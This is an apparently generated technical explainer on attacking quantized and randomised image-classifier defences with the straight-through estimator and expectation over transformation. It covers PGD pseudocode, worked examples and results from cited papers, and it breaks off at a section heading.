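# Straight-through estimator and expectation-over-transformation attacks on quantized and randomised defences

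## Adversarial attacks, and why rounding and randomness get in their way

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take in pixel values and return a score for each possible label. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints the best-known picture of the effect, in which a network labels a photograph of a panda correctly, then labels it a gibbon with high confidence after a faint pattern of noise is added.

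Some proposed defences round the input, or the numbers inside the network, to a few fixed levels. Others add randomness, so that the network computes something slightly different each time it runs. Both have often held up well against standard attacks. But those attacks follow the gradient, which measures how fast the network's error rises as each pixel brightens. Rounding makes the gradient zero, and randomness changes it from one run to the next. Attackers can get around rounding with the straight-through estimator (STE), which ignores the rounding step when computing the gradient, and around randomness with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws.

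### The budget, the score and the attacker's knowledge

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines x′ as an adversarial example for an original x when the distance between them is at most ε and the model misclassifies x′. The usual distance for images is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values normally run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all of them at once, each by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the range.

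Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a given attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) reports 94.46% clean accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-18 network and 0.00% robust accuracy at an attack budget of eight steps. Adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples generated during training, raises robust accuracy a good deal but still leaves it below clean accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at the same budget under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

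Robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robustness, because a better attack could lower it. For example, *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) attacked a model that applies random transformations to photographs. A common attack left the model with 70.79% accuracy, while the paper's own attack, with the same budget, left it with 6.34%.

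Any such number also depends on what the attacker knows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines a white-box attacker as one who has the network's architecture and weights and knows the whole defence, including the probability distribution of any randomness, but not the values the defence will draw when it classifies the finished image. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may keep fresh draws secret, since the defender can replace them at will and nobody can extract them by querying the model. A single random vector added to every output would not qualify, because an attacker could recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

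An adaptive attack is designed against one particular defence after that defence has been fully specified. Carlini and colleagues see very little value in an evaluation without one. Researchers tuned existing attacks against existing defences, so the same settings may well work badly against a new one.

### Projected gradient descent

The attacker wants the allowed change δ that raises the model's error the most:

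maximise J(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, and J is the loss, which rises as the probability the network gives to the correct label falls. Trying every possible change is infeasible because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and even if each could only go up or down by ε, there would be 2³⁰⁷² combinations.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) climbs towards a high loss in small steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step essentially as follows:

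xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) ]

The gradient ∇ₓJ holds one slope for each pixel value. The sign function keeps the direction of each slope and discards its size, so every value moves up or down by the same step α. If a slope is exactly zero, its sign is also zero and the value does not move. The projection Π then moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. The method is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. Gupta and Ajanthan, for example, took 20 steps with ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale. Starting from the original image, a pixel value whose slope keeps its sign reaches the limit in four steps, and the remaining steps let other values reverse direction as the image changes. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε.

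PGD could easily stop at a poor local maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by restarting it from 100,000 random points inside the budget around each of several test images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. PGD is still a standard test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, used runs of 20 and 100 steps with a budget of 8/255. But PGD relies on the model having a useful gradient.

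### Rounding removes the gradient

A quantizer maps a continuous value to the nearest of a few fixed levels. For values between 0 and 1, the uniform quantizer with L levels is

Q(x) = round((L − 1)x) / (L − 1)

*DoReFa-Net* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2016) uses this form with L = 2ᵏ, so each value fits in k bits. With two bits, the levels are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the thresholds between them are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6.

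The derivative of Q at x is the limit of (Q(x + h) − Q(x))/h as h shrinks to zero. At x = 0.40 the output is 1/3 and stays 1/3 for any small h, so the ratio is 0/h and the derivative is zero. The same holds at every point between two thresholds. At the threshold x = 1/2, even the smallest step to one side changes the output by 1/3, so the ratio grows without limit as h shrinks and the derivative does not exist. The derivative is therefore zero everywhere except at the L − 1 thresholds, where it is undefined.

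When the quantizer sits in front of a network, the chain rule gives the slope of the loss with respect to a pixel as the slope with respect to the rounded pixel, multiplied by Q′(x). Since Q′(x) is zero, the product is zero however large the first factor is. The PGD update becomes xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · 0] = xₜ, so the image stays at its starting point no matter how many steps the attack takes. The attack often starts from a random point inside the budget, in which case it only adds one sample of random noise.

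Adversarial examples may still exist when rounding makes the gradient zero. With two-bit rounding, a pixel value of 0.49 becomes 1/3. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) can raise the value by 0.02, and it then rounds to 2/3, so the rounding has magnified the change more than sixteenfold. A value of 0.40 would have to rise by 0.10, which exceeds the budget, so there the rounding blocks the attack. If pixel values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 19% of them would be close enough to a threshold for the attacker to push them across. Coarse rounding therefore blocks many of the attacker's changes and enlarges the rest. The gradient is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which effect is larger.

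Where the rounding happens also matters. A defence can quantize the input, the activations (the values that pass from layer to layer) or the weights (the multipliers fixed by training). If a single neuron multiplies its input x by a weight w, then applying the quantizer Q to the input gives Q(x)·w and applying it to the activation gives Q(w·x). Both have slope zero in x almost everywhere. Rounding the weight instead gives Q(w)·x, which has slope Q(w) because the input never passes through the quantizer.

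Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, make much the same distinction for training, where the relevant gradients are with respect to the weights. Quantized activations make the training objective piecewise constant, with zero gradient almost everywhere, while quantized weights restrict the values the weights can take. A network with quantized weights alone is therefore as differentiable in its input as a full-precision one, and an attacker can run PGD on it unaltered. If such a network resists PGD, the zero derivative of rounding cannot be the reason.

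The gradient can be nonzero even when a network quantizes its activations. Many networks have skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer. If that signal is not rounded, some gradient reaches the input, but it lacks the contribution of the rounded layers. PGD then changes the input, though perhaps in a poor direction.

### Randomness changes the gradient

A random defence computes f(x, θ), where θ is a fresh draw each time the network runs. The draw might determine how much the image is resized, what noise is added, or how values are rounded. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, tried weights that become +1 or −1 at random on every pass, with a probability set by an underlying real number. For example, a stored value of 0.5 becomes +1 with probability 0.75. The network is differentiable in its input on every pass, but each PGD step uses the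 gradient of a different network.

Suppose a defence picks one of two versions of a network with equal probability, and the slope of the loss for some pixel is +3 in one version and −1 in the other. The average slope is +1, so brightening the pixel slightly raises the loss on average. But an attacker who takes one draw per step gets a slope of −1 half the time. PGD keeps only the sign of the slope, so it darkens the pixel by α on those draws and brightens it by α on the others, and the average change is zero.

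Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, describe the problem geometrically. The attacker computes a direction from one set of draws, and the defence classifies the result with another set. For a linear classifier, the distance to the decision boundary along the attacker's direction is

margin / (gradient length × cos φ)

where the margin is the lead of the correct label over the wrong one, and φ is the angle between the attacker's direction and the direction that would best serve against the draws used for classification. At 60° the attacker must go twice as far as necessary. At 90° or more, no distance is enough, because the step does not bring the wrong label any closer.

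Angles near 90° are expected when noise dominates, because two independent random vectors in high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. An image has thousands of dimensions. In a simulation with 1,000-dimensional vectors, Däubener and Fischer found that the expected angle grew with the variance of the gradient and shrank as the average gradient became longer. Their exact condition holds only for linear classifiers, but the mechanism does not depend on linearity.

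Randomised defences can still have a useful average gradient, which EOT estimates by averaging over random draws. Averaging alone doesn't help with rounding, because the average of many zero gradients is still zero. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists EOT among the ways to get past vanishing gradients in quantized networks, but another method has to restore a nonzero gradient first.

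### Robust, or only hard to attack?

Gradient masking is the condition of a model whose gradients do not help an attacker although adversarial examples exist. Where the design of a defence brings it about, Athalye and colleagues speak of obfuscated gradients, and they distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, because the defence contains a non-differentiable operation such as rounding, or because the computation is numerically unstable.
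- Stochastic gradients depend on randomness at test time, so a single sample misestimates the true gradient.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients typically come from defences that run a network over and over, feeding each output back in as the next input. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of all these passes together, and the product shrinks towards zero or becomes uselessly large.

Gradients can also vanish in an ordinary quantized classifier, even when only its weights are quantized. Gupta and Ajanthan traced the apparent robustness of binary neural networks, whose weights take only two values, to vanishing gradients. With the usual loss, the gradient at the output is the difference between the network's probabilities and the correct answer. When the network gives the correct label a probability of almost 1, that difference is almost zero, so little or no gradient reaches the pixels.

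Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

It is still an open question whether a quantized model that resists an attack is robust or whether the attack has just lost its gradient. Huang and colleagues take the second view and call the apparent resistance of heavily quantized networks a false sense of security. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites work by Costa and colleagues in which 8-bit networks on small devices withstood some attacks better than full-precision ones, but adds that the evaluation only reused existing attacks. Those attacks needed only the model's outputs, but that does not settle the question, because an attack that estimates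 a slope by comparing the scores of two nearly identical inputs also gets zero if both round to the same values.

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, ran a more direct test on networks that classify brain recordings (EEG) into four kinds of imagined movement. They attacked simulated 8-bit models that let gradients through. Under PGD, one network, EEGNet, had 22.83% accuracy at full precision and 22.57% at 8 bits. Random guessing gives about 25%, so accuracy this low could have hidden a real difference, but a second network, ShallowConvNet, kept 42.39% and 42.08%. They also made adversarial examples on the full-precision EEGNet and transferred them to the 8-bit one. This left 22.78% accuracy, so it worked no better than attacking the 8-bit model directly, which is evidence that the direct attack had not lost its gradient. However, 8 bits allow 256 levels, and coarser rounding leaves more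 room for both real and apparent robustness.

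## Getting a gradient through a rounding step: the straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator began as a way to train networks whose units switch on or off. Such a unit outputs 1 if its input exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, so training runs into the same zero derivative that an attacker faces. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, compared several remedies. The simplest, which they credited to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, treats the threshold as the identity function during backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the loss back through each layer. The gradient of the loss with respect to the unit's output then passes unchanged to its input.

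Bengio and colleagues tested STE on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a network in which 2,000 on/off units decided which other units to use. STE gave a test error of 1.39%, the lowest in the comparison, while an unbiased estimator, which gives the right gradient on average, gave 1.89%. They described STE as clearly biased. Its gradient has the right sign with a single layer of on/off units, but this isn't guaranteed with more layers.

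### From training to attack

Athalye and colleagues applied the idea to adversarial examples. Suppose a defence puts a preprocessing step g in front of a classifier f, so that the defended model computes f(g(x)). Its gradient is g′(x) · ∇f(z), with z = g(x), which is zero if g rounds the image. But preprocessing must leave the image recognisable, so g(x) ≈ x. The derivative of x with respect to itself is 1, and the attacker writes 1 in place of g′(x):

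gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), with z = g(x)

In practice the attacker rounds the image, computes the gradient of the undefended classifier at the rounded image, and uses that gradient to update the unrounded image.

The argument has a gap, because two functions can be close while their derivatives are not. Two-bit rounding never moves a value between 0 and 1 by more than 1/6, yet its slope is zero almost everywhere. Its average slope is 1, because the input and the output both rise by 1/3 from the centre of one bin (the range of inputs that round to the same level) to the centre of the next.

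*Training Quantised Neural Networks with STE Variants*, by Spallanzani, Leonardi and Benini, shows that many stand-ins for a quantizer equal its average output when its input is noisy. For example, if x = 0.40 and we add uniform noise one bin wide, between −1/6 and +1/6, before rounding, the sum exceeds the threshold of 1/2 with probability 0.2. The output is then 2/3, and otherwise it is 1/3, so its average is exactly 0.40. The average output equals x for every x between 0 and 1, so STE uses the exact slope of the quantizer's average output under this noise.

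### The general method

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in the same paper, runs the real defence on the forward pass. On the backward pass, it replaces a step that has no useful derivative with a surrogate, which can be any differentiable function that roughly matches the step. The step can be anywhere in the network. STE is the case in which the surrogate is the identity.

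For a quantizer Q, a surrogate s and a classifier f, the attack looks like this:

```
function quantize(x):
    forward pass:   return Q(x)         # the real quantizer
    backward pass:  take v, the slope of the loss with respect to Q(x)
                    return v * s'(x)    # the surrogate; s'(x) = 1 for STE

x = x0
repeat T times:
    loss = J(f(quantize(x)), y)
    g    = gradient of loss with respect to x
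    x    = x + alpha * sign(g)
    clip x to within eps of x0, and to the range 0 to 1
    if f(Q(x)) gives a wrong label: return x
return x
```

Everything outside the function is ordinary PGD. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019), a software library of attacks, provides a wrapper that takes the defence and a replacement function for the backward pass, so adding STE to an existing attack takes one line of code. The method is still in use. *QCLR* (2026) proposes quantization as a defence for systems that recognise human actions from skeleton movement, and tests it with PGD and two other gradient attacks, all run through STE.

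### A two-pixel example

Let the defence round each pixel to two bits, Q(x) = round(3x)/3, and let the classifier compute the score

s = Q(x₁) − Q(x₂) + 0.1

A positive score means a correct classification. The image is x = (0.55, 0.47), the budget is ε = 0.06 and the step size is 0.02. The true gradient is zero at the start, so plain PGD does not move. STE replaces both rounding slopes with 1, which gives a gradient of (1, −1). To lower the score, the attacker darkens the first pixel and brightens the second.

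| Step | x₁ | x₂ | Q(x₁) | Q(x₂) | Score with rounding | Score without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.433 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.433 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 1/3 | 2/3 | −0.233 | 0.06 |

The first step does not change the rounded score. The second moves x₂ above the threshold at 1/2, the third moves x₁ back below it, and the classifier fails. The true gradient is zero at all four points.

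Without rounding, the same final image scores +0.06, so the attack succeeded only because of the rounding. Both pixels had already been changed by the maximum allowed amount in the best direction for the attack, so no attack of this size could have fooled the unrounded classifier.

If the pixels instead start at the centres of their bins, (0.67, 0.33), STE gives the same gradient and the attack ends at (0.61, 0.39), which rounds to the same levels as the starting point. The nearest threshold is about 0.17 away and the budget is 0.06, so no attack within the budget can change the rounded image, and the robustness is real. The unrounded classifier would also have survived this attack, with a score of about 0.31. But if the constant in the score were −0.3 instead of +0.1, the attack would push the unrounded score from 0.03 to −0.09 while the rounded score stayed at 0.03, so rounding would have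 prevented a misclassification. STE returns a nonzero gradient in all these cases, so a nonzero gradient from STE doesn't indicate that an adversarial example exists.

### Why the surrogate belongs in the backward pass only

If the attacker also used the surrogate in the forward pass, the whole calculation would be smooth and its gradient exact, but for a different model. With the identity in both passes, the rounding disappears and the attack runs on the undefended classifier. In the two-pixel example, the attacker would read a final score of +0.06 and record a failure, though the real defence misclassifies that image. With a constant of −0.3 and pixels at their bin centres, the attacker would record a success, though the attack fails against the real defence.

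Testing the finished image on the real defence corrects both of these mistakes, but it can't correct a bad search. The score in the example is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere, but in a real network the gradient depends on the values inside it. A ReLU, a common kind of unit, outputs zero and passes no gradient when its input is negative. If rounding switches a ReLU on or off, a smooth forward pass gives the gradient for a state that the defended network is not in. The real forward pass also includes the effect of preprocessing, so if preprocessing removes a change, the loss does not rise and the next gradient is computed from the cleaned image.

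Athalye and colleagues compared BPDA with an attack that uses the surrogate in both passes. That attack was completely ineffective against PixelDefend, which uses an image-generating model to move each input towards more probable images. It was many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones.

Smooth forward passes sometimes work. Sitawarin and colleagues used a smooth version of rounding in both passes in their attack on random transformations. *TAFIM* (2021) adds small changes to photographs of faces so that image-manipulation software fails on them. These changes had to survive JPEG compression, which also rounds, so the paper compared several treatments of the rounding. A wavy staircase in both passes did best, real rounding forwards with the same staircase backwards gave comparable results, and the identity did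 worse. Unlike the identity, the staircase keeps some of the effect of rounding in the forward pass, which may explain why it did better than Athalye and colleagues' results would suggest.

### Choosing a surrogate

When a defence rounds the input, the choice of surrogate often makes no difference to PGD. Each pixel has its own quantizer, so the surrogate's slope scales only that pixel's gradient. PGD then keeps only the sign of each gradient component. In the two-pixel example, any positive slopes, such as 0.2 and 5, would have produced the same path. The choice matters if the slope is zero, or if the attack uses the sizes of the slopes as well as their signs.

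The choice of surrogate also matters when the quantizer is inside the network. Each pixel then affects many rounded units, and backpropagation adds up their contributions, weighted by the surrogate's slopes. Suppose a pixel contributes +2 through a unit near its threshold and −3 through a unit in the middle of a bin. The identity gives both a weight of 1, for a total of −1. A surrogate with slopes of 1.5 near the threshold and 0 in the middle gives a total of +3, so PGD would move the pixel in the opposite direction.

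The identity suits fine rounding and any preprocessing that changes an image only a little. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives JPEG compression as an example. The identity's main fault is bias, because it gives the same slope to a value that a small change could push over a threshold and to one that no allowed change could. It is also a poor fit for defences that substantially rebuild the image. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes its use against defences that add noise to an image and then remove it with a generative model. Computing the full gradient through that model takes a lot of time and memory, so attackers use the identity instead, which ignores the model's effect on the gradient.

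The clipped identity has slope 1 within the quantizer's range and 0 outside it. It suits quantized activations, which often exceed the highest level. Raising a value that is already above that level does not change the output, so zero is the right slope in that direction. Zero can be wrong when the value is lowered. For a two-bit quantizer on the range 0 to 1, an activation of 1.05 rounds to 1. Lowering it by 0.22 would take it below the last threshold, 5/6, and change the output, but the clipped identity still gives a slope of zero. *AdaSTE*, by Le, Høier and colleagues, addresses a similar problem in training binary weights. Its method keeps a sizeable slope for a saturated weight if the update would push the weight back towards its threshold, and lets the slope vanish if the update would push it further away.

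Steep sigmoids and soft staircases imitate the rounding steps, with a large slope near each threshold and a small one between thresholds. They suit an attacker who wants to concentrate on values close to flipping, but if they are too steep, they saturate and the slope between thresholds vanishes. With a steepness of 10, a sigmoid's slope at the centre of a two-bit bin is still about half its maximum. With a steepness of 1,000, the slope there is below 10⁻⁶⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero, so the attacker gets no gradient, just as with plain PGD.

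Some staircases have a slope of exactly zero at every level. *PRIS* (2023), a method for hiding one image inside another, uses a staircase of cosine arcs whose slope rises from 0 at each level to about 1.57 midway between levels. An image whose pixels already sit on the quantizer's levels, such as an ordinary 8-bit image fed to an 8-bit quantizer, would therefore get no gradient until a random start moved it off them.

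Sitawarin and colleagues' version adds the cube of the rounding error to the rounded value, giving round(x) + (x − round(x))³. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) reports that this differs from true rounding by at most 0.125, midway between levels. The slope is zero at the levels and rises to only 0.75 midway. The function still jumps from 0.125 to 0.875 midway between 0 and 1, so its slope accounts for only a quarter of the rise from one level to the next.

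A learned surrogate is a neural network trained to imitate the defence. It can help when the defence changes images in ways that no simple formula captures, but matching the defence's output closely does not ensure that the slopes match. If the surrogate's error is 0.01 · sin(100x), its output is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope is wrong by as much as 1. A perfect surrogate for a quantizer would also have the quantizer's zero slope. *JacQuant* (2026), a training method, avoids this problem by learning the slopes themselves. It keeps the real quantizer in the forward pass and estimates the quantizer's average sensitivity from random perturbations. This is meant to reduce STE's bias near the thresholds and where values saturate.

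### How much the choice can matter

Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking the Spike*, measured how the choice of surrogate affects attacks on spiking neural networks, whose units output 0 or 1 at each of several time steps. These units are step functions, so they pose the same problem as binary activations. The researchers kept the real forward pass, changed only the surrogate, and ran Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with a budget of 0.031. The table shows the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassified after the attack. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are sets of photographs with more classes than CIFAR-10, and HIRE is a form of adversarial training for spiking networks.

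| Surrogate | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ImageNet | VGG-11 with HIRE, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 94.6% | 99.7% | 95.4% |
| Gaussian (erfc) | 90.6% | 99.1% | 95.8% |
| Piecewise linear | 89.9% | 99.5% | 95.9% |
| Sigmoid | 78.8% | 99.8% | 37.9% |
| Rectangle | 75.1% | 87.9% | 94.9% |
| Piecewise exponential | 19.6% | 100.0% | 26.2% |
| Fast sigmoid | 17.4% | 99.3% | 80.8% |

On the first network, an evaluator who happened to choose the fast sigmoid would have reported that the model withstood the attack on 82.6% of these images, compared with 5.4% for the arctangent. No surrogate was best throughout; the piecewise exponential did worst on the HIRE network and best on ImageNet.

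Attacking with the surrogate used in training is also unreliable. On a HIRE network for CIFAR-10, the strongest attack, at 98.5%, used STDB, a surrogate named after HIRE's own training procedure. On the CIFAR-100 network in the table, STDB reached only 68.0%, against 95.9% for the best surrogate. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that reusing the training surrogate can give a false sense of security, and tries several surrogates on each image until one succeeds. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) did the same and also varied the width of each surrogate from 0.25 to 3.0. A wide surrogate supplies a gradient even when a unit is well below its threshold, which can help an attacker whose perturbation budget is large enough to push the unit to that threshold.

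In training, however, the choice of surrogate seems to matter little. Schoenbauer, Moro and Lew (2024) proved in *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* that a large class of surrogates for quantized weights trains a network in almost the same way as STE, once the learning rate and starting weights are adjusted. Those adjustments are unnecessary with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's updates. Spallanzani and colleagues found that the shape of the surrogate had at most a minor effect on the accuracy of networks they trained on CIFAR-10.

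These results do not carry over to attacks on quantized activations. In training, each weight has its own quantizer, and the optimiser can compensate for a change in slope by moving that weight faster or slower. PGD on a quantized input is similar, because its sign step discards the size of the slope. An attacker facing quantized activations controls only the image and can't adjust each activation separately, so the surrogates determine how the effects of each pixel add up. The attacker also can't choose a better starting point outside the budget.

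### Step size, iterations and bin width

The attacker should keep a continuous copy of the image and round only inside the forward pass. Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025), in *Beyond Discreteness*, make this point about training, where updates to a continuous copy of the weights add up over time but rounding after every update could cancel each small step. In the two-pixel example, an attacker who stored the rounded image would start from (0.67, 0.33) and move each pixel by 0.02. The next rounding would return both pixels to their starting values, since a pixel has to move at least 1/6 in one step to reach another level.

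With a continuous copy, the step size can be much smaller than a bin, but it must be large enough for the budget ε. The number of steps times the step size must be at least ε for a pixel to reach the limit, and at least 2ε for it to cross from one limit to the other. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* used a step size of 2.5ε divided by the number of steps, which gives a total of 2.5ε and meets both conditions.

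The width of the bins determines how the attack proceeds. With 8-bit rounding the levels are 1/255 apart, so a step of 2/255 moves every pixel by two levels. Rounding has little effect, and ordinary PGD settings should work. With 2-bit rounding the levels are 1/3 apart, so under a budget of 8/255 most pixels cannot cross a threshold and none can cross more than one. The attack becomes a search for the best combination of pixels to push across a threshold.

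Small steps help in this search because the attacker can recompute the gradient between flips. If pixel values were spread evenly, a step of 2/255 would move about 2.4% of them across a threshold, or about 72 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. A single step of 8/255 would move about 289 across, based on one gradient. If no value crosses a threshold, the rounded image and the gradient stay the same, and the step only brings pixels closer to their thresholds. An attacker who stops because the loss has been flat for a few steps may therefore stop too early, as the first step of the two-pixel example shows.

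Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients, because each step is slightly wrong and the errors have to average out. Their attacks used between 100 and 10,000 iterations. For quantized activations, no simple rule links step size to bin width, because how far a change in the image moves each activation depends on the network. The attacker has to try several step sizes and add iterations until the results stop improving.

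### When the direction is a useful one

Crossing a threshold from level a to level b changes the loss by J(b) − J(a). STE estimates this change as J′(a) · (b − a), using only the slope at the current level. *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (2023) proves that STE is a first-order approximation of this kind for units that choose their level at random, and *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) gives a short derivation. The approximation is exact if the loss is linear between the two levels, but it can have the wrong sign if the loss curves.

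For example, let the loss be J(z) = (z − 0.4)², and let a pixel have the value 0.45, which rounds to 1/3. Pushing the pixel over the threshold, so that it rounds to 2/3, would raise the loss by 0.067. But the slope at 1/3 is −0.133, so STE predicts a fall of 0.044, and the attack moves the pixel away from the threshold. *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* proposes a correction, ReinMax, that averages the slopes at the two levels. In this example the average is 0.2, and multiplying it by the distance of 1/3 between the levels gives the exact change in loss, 0.067. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) notes that ReinMax has less bias than STE but much higher variance.

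When the levels are further apart, the loss can curve more between them. *Few Bits, One Law* (2026) derives an error for STE that grows in proportion to the distance between a value and its rounded version. For values between 0 and 1, that distance is at most 1/510 with 8 bits and 1/6 with 2 bits, which is 85 times as large. *Q-MINO* (2026) also says the mismatch between the forward and backward passes can be worst in 2-bit and 4-bit networks. A failed STE attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a 2-bit model than for an 8-bit one.

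A biased direction can still be useful if it makes an angle of less than 90° with the true gradient. Yin and colleagues proved that this holds, on average, for a small network with one layer of binary activations and random Gaussian inputs. Averaging the loss over all possible inputs makes it smooth, so it has a true gradient to compare with. They tried three surrogates: the identity, the ReLU (slope 1 above zero and 0 below) and the clipped ReLU (slope 1 only between 0 and 1). None of them gave an average surrogate gradient that pointed against the true gradient. Small enough steps always lowered the loss with the ReLU and the clipped ReLU, but not with the identity, because its average gradient does not vanish at certain local minima and training cannot settle there.

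Their experiments showed the same instability. On a ResNet-20 with four-bit activations, training reached 91.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the clipped ReLU, 86.59% with the ReLU and 54.16% with the identity. When they continued training the two better networks with the identity at a tiny learning rate, the loss rose within 20 passes through the data.

Later theory extends these results under similarly narrow conditions. Jeong and colleagues replaced the average over all inputs with a finite sample, for a network with binary weights and activations. With n inputs per unit, a sample on the order of n² is enough for the weights averaged over training to converge to the optimum, and a sample on the order of n⁴ is enough for the weights themselves to reach it. If the labels are noisy, the weights repeatedly reach the optimum exactly and then leave it. In their experiments, STE failed on non-Gaussian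 data until they normalised it. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) shows that the identity surrogate can follow the slope of an actual function, because under certain conditions training a two-layer binary network with it is exactly equivalent to gradient descent on a simple convex loss.

These theorems all concern training, where the gradient is with respect to the weights and many examples smooth out its errors. An attacker changes the pixels of one image, and the theorems don't guarantee that the STE gradient will point in the right direction there. The recurrence that Jeong and colleagues found suggests testing the image on the real defence after every step, as the pseudocode does, because an attack may reach a successful image and then move away from it.

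Measured changes in the loss could also correct the direction of the STE gradient. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) does this in training by combining STE with gradient estimates from randomly perturbed weights. It argues that a biased gradient can match an unbiased one with less computation if it points roughly the right way and varies less. In an attack, the perturbations would have to be large enough to push some values over a rounding threshold, since otherwise the measured change would be zero too.

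## Getting a gradient through randomness: expectation over transformation

Expectation over transformation began as a way to make adversarial images that still work when photographed from a new angle or in different light, since ordinary ones often fail under these changes. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) looked for patterns that fool a classifier on average over many random viewpoints, lighting conditions and camera noise. They 3D-printed a turtle with such a pattern and took 100 photographs of it. The classifier labelled it a rifle, a class the researchers had picked at random, in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in 2. Fooling the classifier across a wider range of transformations generally required a larger change to the image.

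An attacker can't predict which random values a randomised defence will draw, just as they can't predict the position of the camera. In their 2018 study of obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues therefore used EOT against defences that randomise the image or the network.

### The objective and its gradient

The attacker maximises the average loss over the defence's random draws θ:

maximise E_θ[ J(f(x + δ, θ), y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

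There is usually no formula for this average. But the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so the gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E_θ[ J(f(x, θ), y) ] = E_θ[ ∇ₓ J(f(x, θ), y) ]

The attacker can estimate the right-hand side by running the defence k times and averaging the k gradients. The rest of the attack is ordinary PGD:

```
x = x0 + random change within eps
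repeat T times:
    g = 0
    repeat k times:
        theta = a new random draw
        g = g + gradient of J(f(x, theta), y) with respect to x
    x = x + alpha * sign(g / k)
    clip x to within eps of x0, and to the range 0 to 1
return x        # then test x on new draws
```

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library, provides a wrapper that does the averaging, so existing attacks can use it without changes. Unlike the STE attack in the previous section, the EOT attack continues after the first misclassification, which may be due to chance. Sitawarin and colleagues advise attackers of random models to keep raising the expected loss.

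Swapping the gradient and the average is valid only if the loss for each draw varies continuously with the image. Rounding breaks this condition, so an attack on a defence that combines rounding with noise also needs a surrogate for the rounding step. The swap also requires that the probabilities of the draws do not depend on the image. Otherwise, the average gradient leaves out how changes in those probabilities affect the average loss.

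### Two early results

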